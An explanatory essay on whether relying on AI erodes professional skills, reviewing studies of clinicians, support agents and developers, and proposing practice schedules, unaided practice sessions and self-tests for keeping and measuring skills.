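The best-known evidence that AI has weakened experts' skills comes from four Polish clinics. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

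Unaided detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. This fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The clinics' workload also changed in the months when AI arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained, but they had no record of how long each doctor looked.

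In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found alone before it arrived. This is odd because Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. The data would fit either a decline in the doctors' skill, only half of which the AI made up for, or a change in the patients that lowered detection both with and without AI.

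The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, but the difference between these falls could easily be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one.

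Even if AI did cause the fall, disuse may not be the reason. The doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so they hadn't stopped practising. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors' ability may have been intact, and a refresher course might help them little.

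Data from similar clinics without AI over the same months would have helped show how much of the drop was due to AI. If their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 24%, AI probably wouldn't have caused about four of the six points. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the study, told Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* in June 2026 that more research was needed to confirm the effect.

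### Evidence that skills can hold up

A longer colonoscopy study suggests the opposite. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years after it introduced a similar AI system. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI was introduced kept improving at the examinations they did without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

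*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors. But inexperience can't explain why the two studies disagree, because every doctor in the Polish study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Okumura's study is larger and much longer than the Polish one, but it is also observational, and the doctors might have improved even faster without AI. Together, the two studies don't settle whether AI weakens this skill at all, but they make it unlikely that every expert who uses such a system gets steadily worse.

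Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people can even keep part of what they gain from AI. They studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company whose AI system suggested replies during live conversations. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that agents with the system resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents seemed to have picked up ways of communicating from stronger colleagues through the AI's suggestions.

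This is good news for new employees, but it is weak evidence about whether experts lose skills, because newer and less skilled support agents gained the most and had the least to lose. The support agents also kept doing much of the job themselves. They could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and use what they had learned in the next conversation. Tsipursky thinks this feedback may be why the gains lasted, though the study didn't test that. An engineer who accepts a finished patch from an AI agent gets much less of this feedback.

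A case from accounting is closer to full delegation. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had used an automated system (not AI) for more than a decade. When they lost the system, Scientific American reports, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had kept working as accountants the whole time but had stopped doing the tasks the software did for them.

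### How long to wait between sessions

You can use Tatel's line to choose how long to go between practice sessions. Suppose you want to keep at least two-thirds of what training added to your accuracy. You can then lose at most a third of 1.49, or about 0.50. Solving 0.25 + 0.078 × months = 0.50 gives about three months. To keep three-quarters, you would need to practise about every six or seven weeks, and to keep half, about every six months.

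Research on spacing offers another way to decide how often to refresh a skill. Reviewing too soon adds little because you have hardly forgotten anything, but if you wait too long, you have to relearn much of the material. Cepeda and colleagues (2008) taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, who reviewed them once and took a test later. The longer people had to remember the facts after the review, the longer the best gap before it. For a test a week after the review, the best gap was about 20–40% of that week, or one to three days. For a test a year later, it was about 5–10% of the year, or roughly three to five weeks.

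So the gap should grow with the time the memory has to last, but not in proportion. Someone who wants to stay ready for a year could reasonably do a first review after about a month.

Neither method was designed for programmers or writers. Cepeda's participants learned separate facts, which a person either recalls or doesn't. Some of a programmer's knowledge is like that, such as the name of a command, but losing it matters least because a manual can supply it. Finding the cause of a bug involves choosing what to check next and keeping track of what each result rules out, which is more like the navigation that Casner's pilots struggled with. Working out an argument is probably similar.

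Tatel's figures don't cover such skills either, because the analysis left out tasks without physical movement. Mental skills may fade faster than physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found greater losses on tasks that demanded more thinking. Tatel also repeated Arthur and colleagues' analysis using only physical skills from studies of the same era, and the loss of accuracy in the first week shrank from about 1.01 standard deviations across all measures to 0.13. The tasks left out, which included memorising nonsense syllables and searching for letters, may have accounted for much of the early loss. But Tatel's search also found different studies, which could explain some of the difference.

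There are also reasons to refresh skills less often. Many people in this research had learned the skill only recently, and a programmer with fifteen years' experience may forget more slowly. Ordinary work can also keep part of a skill alive. In Tatel's analysis, people lost about 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy a month when they had occasional chances to perform the task during the break. The average loss was only about 0.08 a month, which suggests that occasional use can prevent much of the decline in accuracy, but the same benefit didn't appear for speed.

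Hardly anyone has measured how using AI affects reasoning over time. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed claims with an AI and judged whether they were true. Over the four weeks, participants became less accurate at judging new claims immediately after using the AI. The study had no group without AI, so, as with the Polish decline, AI use may not have been the cause. Four weeks is also too short a period to base a yearly refresher schedule on.

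### A schedule for one year

The programmer from the earlier calculation wants to be able to debug without AI at short notice. They still read code every day when reviewing an agent's changes, so reading needs little extra practice, but the agent now finds nearly all the bugs. The refresher schedule should therefore count from the last time the programmer found a difficult bug alone, not from the last day at work.

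| Session | Gap | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | – | Restores the skill after a long spell of relying on the agent |
| 1 February | 4 weeks | About 8% of a year, within Cepeda's range |
| 3 May | 13 weeks | Should keep about two-thirds of the gain, on Tatel's line |
| 2 August | 13 weeks | The same |
| 1 November | 13 weeks | The same |

If each session took three hours, the schedule would take 15 hours a year, compared with 40 in the earlier example. Debugging would then be worth keeping even if the chance of needing it without AI were only 10% a year, because the expected time spent relearning it would be 20 hours a year, more than the 15 spent practicing. But nobody has tested whether five three-hour sessions are enough, and they might not be enough for someone who has to repair a payment system at night.

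The programmer can adjust the gaps based on how the sessions go. If the May session goes much worse than the February one on a bug of similar difficulty, the next gap should be about six weeks instead of 13. If it goes just as well, the programmer could try waiting five or six months. A single bad session may only mean the bug was unusually hard, so it makes sense to try a second bug before changing the schedule. Recording wrong diagnoses as well as the time taken also helps, since accuracy seems to fade sooner than speed.

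## Planning practice without AI

After scheduling practice sessions, a person still has to decide what to do in each one and whether they are worth the time.

### The argument and its premises

The case for setting aside time to practise without AI goes like this:

1. People gain a skill mainly by using it themselves, and lose it if they stop.
2. When an assistant does the work, its user gets less of that practice.
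3. The rest of the job doesn't make up for the missing practice.
4. A modest amount of unaided practice is enough to gain or keep the skill.
5. The skill is worth more than the practice costs.

If all five are true, the person should practise the skill without AI.

The first premise has the strongest support, although beginners also learn a good deal from worked examples. The second is well supported when the assistant can give a finished answer, as in the chess and school experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from ordinary use of a commercial learning platform. Over nearly three years and millions of interactions, generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. But the premise is weaker when AI explains an idea or provides an example to study, as the cover-letter experiments showed.

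How AI use affects learning may also depend on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined competitive programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Most users whose records showed more of these signs improved more slowly, but those on the teams for two major contests that ban AI did not. Perhaps the people who qualify for these teams are the ones who use AI without letting it replace their practice. The signs are ambiguous, though, because programmers who improve without AI also solve more problems at the first attempt.

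How well the third premise holds depends on how much of the work people in a given job still do themselves. The fourth is the weakest, because nobody has measured how many hours of unaided practice keep someone good at debugging or writing. The fifth is partly a matter of judgement, but the time practice takes is easy to estimate.

### What counts as deliberate practice

In 1993 the psychologists Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised alone in each year of their lives. By age 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours in total, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers called this kind of solitary work deliberate practice.

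Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, set out four conditions for it:

- A qualified teacher works out what this particular student could improve next.
- The student has a clear idea of the goal, such as how a passage should sound.
- The exercise gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
- The student tries again and again, changing something each time.

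Purposeful practice is working on a specific weakness without regular guidance from a teacher, while naive practice is just playing the game or doing the job. Ten years of professional programming may be mostly naive practice. The sessions described below are purposeful practice by this definition, though many people would call them deliberate practice. An AI critic might do some of what a teacher does, but nobody has shown that it can replace one.

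### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies with more than 11,000 participants to find out how closely practice hours went with performance. The overall correlation was 0.35. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that practice can account for statistically, which is 12%. The share varied a great deal between fields:

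| Field | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 0.05 | Under 1% |

The last row, which may discourage anyone planning to practise programming, rests on only seven results from 321 people, including programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that practice may be less well defined in professions, or that people in some studies already differed in expertise. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018) later published a *Corrigendum*, and Ericsson and Harwell give the overall share as 14%.

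Ericsson and Harwell object that most of the 88 studies didn't measure deliberate practice. Some counted hours spent in lectures. One study of athletes included time spent watching their sport on television, which state-level athletes did nearly twice as much as international ones. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, the share rose to 29%. Correcting for measurement error then raised it to 61%.

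The correction works like this:

corrected share = observed share ÷ (reliability of practice estimates × reliability of performance scores)

A reliability of 1 means no measurement error. Ericsson and Harwell put the reliability of people's recalled practice hours at 0.6, and their result implies about 0.8 for performance. If both were 0.8, correcting for measurement error would raise the 29% to 45% instead of 61%, so the 61% depends heavily on how badly people remember their practice.

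*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* describes a repeat of the violin study that did not reproduce its core finding. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson replied that two of the critics had co-written an analysis in which practice-related variables explained over half of the variation in peak chess ratings. In their rejoinder, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, the critics accept that practice is important but conclude that it usually explains less than half of the variation in performance.

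This dispute matters less for planning a session than it seems to, because it is about why people differ in skill, not whether practice helps. If every programmer at a firm had practised for 5,000 hours, the amount of practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even if none of them could have written any code without practice.

Ericsson and Harwell review a study of pianists that bears more closely on keeping a skill. Older professionals who still practised for 10 to 15 hours a week matched young experts on tasks typical of musical performance. They had accumulated nearly 58,000 hours of solitary practice, compared with about 18,000 for the young pianists, yet played no better. Their practice over the last ten years predicted their performance better than their career total did. That fits the idea that people have to keep practising, though pianists whose playing was declining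 may also have lost interest in practice. Few people with office jobs could spare 10 hours a week to practise.

### Recalling instead of rereading

Psychologists have better evidence on how to practise the parts of a skill that depend on memory. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read a short passage. Some then read it again, while others wrote down as much as they could remember and got no feedback. These are the shares of the passage that they recalled on a later test:

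| After the first reading | 5 minutes later | 1 week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read it again | 81% | 42% |
| Tried to recall it | 75% | 56% |

WashU's *Repeated test-taking better for retention than repeated studying, research shows* reports that students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but less by the second day. In a second experiment, students who had read a passage four times expected to remember the most, but after a week they recalled 40% of it, while students who had read it once and tried to recall it three times remembered 61%.

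A programmer who asks an assistant for the same command every week is doing something like rereading, because the answer looks familiar each time but the programmer never has to produce it. Trying to recall the command first takes a few seconds, and the assistant can then confirm or correct it. Some research supports this order. Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, found that alternating study and tests worked best in one of two experiments with word lists. *Generalizing test-enhanced learning from the laboratory to the classroom* (2007) recommends short-answer or essay questions, followed by feedback.

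These experiments tested memory for words and passages, so for a skill such as debugging, retrieval practice can only be part of a session.

### A session in seven steps

The session below takes about an hour.

1. **Pick one weakness.** Look through recent work for something that went wrong more than once, or that you handed over because you were unsure of it. "Debugging" is too broad. "I change the code before I know what is wrong" is about right.
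2. **Choose a task that is slightly too hard.** You should be able to start it but not be sure of finishing. If possible, pick one with an answer you can check. An assistant can prepare the task beforehand, as long as you don't look at the solution.
3. **Remove the assistant.** Log out, turn off suggestions in the editor and block the sites. Search engines need attention as well, because they may put an AI answer above the results. Ordinary manuals are fine.
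4. **Set a time limit**, such as 35 minutes, so that getting stuck doesn't take up the whole afternoon.
5. **Attempt it and keep a record.** Write down your guesses, your answer and how confident you are. Otherwise it's easy to believe afterwards that you had nearly got it.
6. **Bring the assistant back as an examiner, then as a critic.** First have it ask you questions about your attempt, and answer them from memory. Then have it point out faults without correcting them, and make the corrections yourself.
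7. **Do a variant several days later.** Keep the weakness the same but change the setting, so that remembering the first answer doesn't help.

#### Coding

Suppose a programmer tends to change code before knowing what is wrong with it. The day before, they ask an agent to plant one fault in a copy of a small project and save the explanation in a file they won't open yet. The project sorts customers' requests for help, and after the agent's change, labels from one request start to appear on the next. Twenty minutes into the search, the programmer reaches this function:

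```python
def add_label(label, labels=[]):
    labels.append(label)
    return labels
```

In this session, the programmer must write down a guess and a prediction before running or changing any code. The programmer guesses that something survives from one call to the next. If so, the first call in a fresh program should return one label and the second should return two, and they do. According to the Python manual, Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, so every call that doesn't supply its own list shares that one. The programmer fixes the fault by making a new list inside the function.

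The agent then asks what the original function would do if the caller supplied a list. (The function would add the label to the caller's own list, which might also be a surprise.) The agent also reads the notes and asks which earlier guesses the programmer dropped without testing.

For the variant, the agent hides a related fault in a shopping program. In `baskets = [[]] * 2`, both baskets refer to the same list, though they look separate, so tea added to the first also appears in the second.

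#### Writing

Here the weakness is claiming more than the evidence supports. The writer has 35 minutes to advise a shop, in about 200 words, on whether to keep offering free delivery after a trial. These are the invented figures:

| | November | December, with free delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 400 | 460 |
| Average order | £30 | £27 |
| Delivery cost to the shop, per order | £0 | £3 |

The draft begins, "Free delivery worked, because orders rose by 15%." While writing the second paragraph, the writer calculates that sales rose from £12,000 to £12,420, but delivery cost £1,380, which left the shop with £11,040. The writer now recommends ending the offer, because "free delivery brought in more orders, but not enough to pay for itself".

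The writer then gives the assistant the draft and asks it to point out any claim that goes beyond the figures, without rewriting anything. It picks out "free delivery brought in more orders". Many shops are busier in December, so the extra orders might have come anyway. The writer had caught one overstatement but missed this one, and now has to decide what the figures can support.

A week later, the writer gets facts about a school that had fewer late pupils in the same month that it delayed the start of lessons by 20 minutes and a bus company added a route.

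#### Reasoning

This session is for someone who confuses the share of real cases a test catches with the share of its positive results that are correct. They get 15 minutes to solve this problem. A program checks 2,000 expense claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. What share of the flagged claims are fraudulent?

They answer 90% and rate their confidence at 8 out of 10. The assistant, as examiner, asks only how many honest claims the program flags. They close the assistant again and count. The program flags 18 of the 20 fraudulent claims and 99 of the 1,980 honest ones, so 18 of the 117 flagged claims, or about 15%, are fraudulent. The confidence rating is worth keeping because it shows that they wouldn't have noticed this mistake.

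In the variant, the person works backwards to find how many honest claims the program could flag if half of its flags are to be right. The answer is only 18 of the 1,980 honest claims, or about 0.9%. It's better to mix this question with several unrelated ones, so that the person has to recognise the kind of problem as well as solve it.

### AI-free days at work

Some organisations set aside whole days or regular sessions for working without AI. BCG, the consulting firm, reports that a large Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, and that an American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day hackathon without AI. *No AI Fridays*, a campaign by lazilyevaluated, asks software teams to write code by hand one day a week. It lists one adopter and may be partly a joke. In *No Sloptober*, Onarheim (2026) challenged people to give up tools based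 on language models for all of October.

No published trial seems to have assigned people to AI-free days or sessions and then tested their skill. The seven-step routine therefore rests on indirect evidence from research on practice and memory, which mostly predates AI assistants, and from experiments in which people practised briefly with or without AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unassisted work, but that is a proposal too.

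In the largest relevant trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely relative to the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations), and time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group also felt more competent (by 0.18 standard deviations). This is encouraging, but the researchers did not test whether participants were actually more competent.

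In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to keep diaries during four working days without language models. Some understood their work better because they had to build the reasoning themselves, and several felt that the results were more their own. Participants also put tasks off, accepted lower standards and, in one case, worked overtime.

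Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days* describes a shorter experiment in which about 120 people used AI as much as possible for one day and avoided it for another. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use it. Atlassian sells AI software and reports no measure of skill. A single day without AI may be a good way to find out which tasks you no longer feel able to do alone, but it is probably too short to make you much better at them.

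### What the hours cost

Suppose AI doubles what someone produces in an hour. In a 40-hour week they produce as much as they could in 80 hours alone. If they work without AI for two of those hours, they produce 38 × 2 + 2 = 78, a loss of 2.5%. In general,

share of output lost = (unaided hours ÷ total hours) × (1 − 1 ÷ *m*)

where *m* is the number of times AI multiplies output.

| Effect of AI on output | Unaided hours a week | Weekly output | Loss |
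|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 2 | 78 instead of 80 | 2.5% |
| Multiplies it by five | 2 | 192 instead of 200 | 4% |
| Doubles it | 8 | 72 instead of 80 | 10% |
| Multiplies it by five | 8 | 168 instead of 200 | 16% |

Two hours of practice without AI is 5% of a 40-hour week, so it reduces the week's output by at most 5%, however powerful AI becomes. The loss is the full 5% if the person spends the time on exercises whose results nobody can use, such as finding planted bugs. Practising on real work loses less output, but real work rarely comes with an answer to check against.

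The No AI Fridays campaign argues that if AI makes people so productive, a team can easily go one day a week without it. A team whose output AI has multiplied by five would still produce more than four times what it could without AI if it worked unaided on Fridays. But the bigger the gain from AI, the more output the team loses each Friday, and a competitor with the same fivefold gain that uses AI all week would produce 19% more.

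Two hours a week is also more than some people need. It adds up to 96 hours over 48 weeks, while the earlier debugging schedule takes 15 hours, less than 1% of the working year. The larger amount makes more sense for someone who is learning a new skill or maintaining several.

### Who should pay

Labour economists' standard answer to who should pay for training goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s. Employers have good reason to pay for training that is useful only at their own firm. If workers can take a skill elsewhere, they get much of the benefit and should expect to bear much of the cost, perhaps through lower pay. Workers can take debugging and writing skills to any employer, so on this view they should mostly practise them in their own time.

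An employer that expects someone to take over when an AI agent fails, or to answer for the agent's work, is relying on that person's unaided skill. Practice is then part of the job, like a fire drill, and should happen in paid hours. It is reasonable for workers to use their own time to practice other skills, such as those they want for a job interview or for pleasure. Freelancers have to cover all their practice time themselves, but can build it into their rates if clients will accept that.

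It is also hard to be the only employee practicing without AI. Anyone who works without it for two hours looks slower than colleagues who use it, and Oh and colleagues' participants already saw not using AI as a disadvantage. A manager can remove this problem by giving the whole team the same practice hours. Some managers instead push employees to use AI more. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month.

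Few employers have done much to prevent the loss of skills. BCG asked 70 senior executives about the problem, and half said they already saw it in their organisations, but only one in ten companies had a company-wide strategy or targeted projects to deal with it. These are executives' impressions, and BCG sells advice to such companies. In one of BCG's examples, junior staff at Shell have to frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis alone before using AI to refine it. The practice costs Shell little because it can use the analysis. BCG says early results are good but gives no figures.

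### How such plans fail

People drift towards easy tasks, particularly when someone counts how many they do. At the company that Gong and colleagues studied, 31% of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. When the company halved its target, the number of queries fell by 30%, and nearly all of the drop came from these queries. If an employer required two hours of unaided work a week, people would probably spend them on easy tasks such as tidying up files. The employer would do better to protect the time and let each person choose a weakness to practise, with help from a colleague who knows their work. If someone finishes three sessions in a row without a mistake, the tasks are too easy.

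Practice without feedback can also bring little improvement. Ericsson and Harwell describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine practising music alone. The children didn't notice their mistakes, played each piece through a few times and hardly improved. Adults can also fail to improve when they write essays that nobody reads. An AI critic helps, but it may rate weak work too highly or miss a fault, so its feedback is worth checking against tests, an answer key or, occasionally, an expert's opinion.

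The most common problem is probably that people slip back into using AI. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI sites in people's browsers and offered $80 for staying away, but only 81% of those who finished the 14 days complied fully. Nearly a quarter of Atlassian's participants reached for AI without thinking on their day off from AI. One executive told BCG that staff now used training days to generate content with AI instead of learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people left fewer answers to an assistant when feedback made them think about how they were using it. Logging every lapse might have some of the same effect, though nobody has tested that.

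Postponing is harder to spot because it doesn't break any rule. Someone can get through an AI-free Friday by answering email and leaving the difficult report until Monday, as some participants in Oh and colleagues' study did. Choosing the task before the day begins makes this less likely.

Finally, even a plan that works is a waste of time if the skill isn't worth keeping. One of the ten diarists, a graduate student in computer science, decided during the four days that learning to code wasn't worth the time for a researcher who would never have to write a program without AI. If the student is right, two hours of coding practice a week would only take time away from research.

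## Testing whether the skill is still there

A programmer who follows the debugging schedule for a year still won't know whether it has worked. They can't judge by the code they have shipped, because an agent did much of the work.

Results achieved with help can overstate what a person will do alone. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues used results from the middle session, when some people had a help button, to predict how quickly everyone would place objects correctly in the last session, when nobody did. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct placements a minute for people who had used the button, and too low by 0.15 for those who hadn't. Button users managed 3.42 a minute, so the prediction overstated their rate by about 6%. The error was small, but the button revealed only one object at a time and using it lowered the player's score. The error could be much larger for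 someone whose agent writes whole patches.

### How well people judge themselves

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their work with AI comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks allowed AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

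This mistake is easy to make because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Researchers can compare averages, but they can't observe that missing time either. Lijo (2026) re-analysed the same 246 tasks in *Counting the Bandages* and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the measure, while AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

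*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 and did not repeat the slowdown. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results are also consistent with no change. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers left out some of the tasks where AI would help most. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two Anthropic models. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, but the pilot had no group without AI.

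So developers who say today that AI speeds them up are probably right, though probably not about how much. The 2025 trial still matters because experienced developers working on their own projects misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

These results all concern how much AI helps, and a person could be wrong about that and still judge their own ability well. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, which used short tasks such as adding two numbers. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, and it saved 7.5. But they expected to need 99 seconds alone, close to the 94 that others took. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people predicted their scores on a six-question fractions test without AI, and on average they guessed too low. Those who had practised alone were off by 0.93 questions and those who had practised with an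 ordinary assistant by 0.53, a difference that could easily be chance.

Other experiments found overconfidence. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested several ways of learning with AI on 85 people. Those who used a standard chat assistant felt they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with law-school logic problems in which AI raised scores by about three points, while people rated themselves about four points too high. Since people err in both directions, no standard correction works for self-assessments, and someone who feels rusty may still have the skill.

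### A fair test for one person

Trattner designed a protocol for studies of fact-checking, and most of it works for one person testing another skill.

The first test should come before the person starts relying on AI. Someone who already relies on it can still take a test now and compare later results with it. Old work, such as code from 2021, gives a rough idea of what they could do before, though they probably chose those tasks themselves and had more time than a test would allow.

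Each test needs new tasks, or it will partly measure memory, and the tasks have to be as hard as those in the other tests. Trattner warns that a change in score between two sets of questions doesn't measure skill loss if nobody has checked that the sets are comparable. A simple solution is to prepare all the tasks at once and split them at random. The programmer could ask an agent to plant one fault in each of 60 small programs, save the answers unread, and randomly divide the programs into three sets of 20. If they asked for a new set every year, a better agent might plant subtler faults, and the programmer would seem to be getting worse. Trying a few spare problems first also helps, because a test they can solve completely can't show improvement and may not show a small loss.

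For the later test, Trattner suggests a delay of perhaps 7 to 14 days after the last practice. A programmer who practises every 13 weeks could instead test just before the next session, when the skill is likely to be weakest. The gap between the last practice and the test should be the same each time.

One overall score can hide a problem, such as the particular weakness in debugging that Shen and Tamkin found, so it makes sense to score at least three things separately:

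| Score | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Producing | Write a function from an empty file that passes tests you haven't seen | Write a 200-word recommendation from a page of facts |
| Explaining | Predict what unfamiliar code will do, and say why | Say which facts support each step of someone else's argument |
| Finding errors | Locate a planted fault | Mark the claims that go beyond the facts |

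One part of a skill test should not reveal the answers to another. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, people scrolled between questions and worked out answers from code shown elsewhere in the quiz, so the researchers split the quiz across several pages.

Writing has no automatic tests, and a marker who knows which pieces are recent may look for decline. The writer can remove the dates, mix old and new pieces together, and ask a colleague or an AI model to mark them all in one sitting.

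### Catching planted mistakes

A test for people who review AI output needs to include some sound work, because finding a fault is easier when you know there is one.

A colleague could take 20 pieces of AI work that have already passed a careful review, plant one mistake in each of ten, and shuffle them. The reviewer then says which pieces contain a mistake and where it is. The faulty and sound pieces need separate scores, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all ten mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches seven mistakes and rejects two sound pieces, then a year later catches nine but rejects six sound pieces. The reviewer has become more suspicious, and is probably no better at telling good work from bad.

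Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. Lijo applies a standard formula to checks of AI drafts. After *k* checks without a failure, you can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

For ten planted mistakes, all caught, this comes to 26%. The reviewer could still be missing a quarter of such mistakes.

Reviewers may also look harder in a test than at work, since they know many of the pieces are faulty. Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI model checked drafts containing nine figures. When Lijo told the model errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, instead of none. People may not behave like the model, but Bainbridge's argument about watching for rare events is a reason to expect something similar. The test would be more realistic if the colleague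 slipped two or three mistakes into a month of ordinary reviews and kept a list so that none reached a customer.

### Keeping the assistant out

Shen and Tamkin struggled to get people to work without AI. In their first pilot, which had 39 participants, about 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. They copied the instructions into an assistant and pasted back the result. The second pilot had 107 participants and stricter warnings, and about 25% still broke the rule. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens. The recordings from the next two pilots, with 20 people each, confirmed that the group without AI had complied.

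Cheating on this scale would make a company's test of its staff misleading. Suppose employees can solve 60% of the problems alone and an assistant can solve all of them. If a quarter of the staff secretly use it, the average score will be 70%, and managers will overestimate their staff's unaided skill.

Asking people whether they cheated is a weak safeguard. *Designing Against Deskilling* excluded only 11 of 715 people after an honesty check, which could mean that few cheated or that few admitted it.

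People can also avoid the test. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If a company makes its test voluntary, the employees who rely most on AI will probably skip it, and the average score will again be too high.

Someone testing themselves has less reason to cheat, but may still accept an autocomplete suggestion out of habit. Recording the screen makes this easy to check. They should also decide in advance which other tools to allow, and use the same rules in every test. METR's first trial allowed search engines even though some used AI, but a downloaded manual is safer now.

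### What one score can show

Suppose the programmer finds 16 of the 20 faults, or 80%. Someone whose true success rate is 80% won't get exactly 16 every time. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies by luck:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.09

Here *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of problems. Each score therefore has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

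Luck affects both test scores, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 9, or about 13 points. Luck alone will rarely produce a difference twice that size, so a fall has to be roughly 25 points, such as from 16 faults to 11, to be distinguishable from luck. Even this threshold is slightly too low, because it treats the 80% as known. A standard test without that assumption gives *p* = 0.09 for 16 against 11, and the second score would have to be 10 for *p* to fall just below 0.05.

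A test this short will miss most moderate losses. If the programmer's true success rate fell from 80% to 65%, they would find at least five fewer faults only about 30% of the time.

Pooling several tests helps:

| Problems before and after | Standard error of each score | Fall that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 points | 25 points |
| 40 | 6 points | 18 points |
| 80 | 4.5 points | 13 points |

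Quadrupling the number of problems halves the error. But at ten minutes each, 80 problems take more than 13 hours, almost as long as a year of practice on the earlier schedule. Pooling tests from different months also means a recent decline takes longer to show, because the older scores keep the average high.

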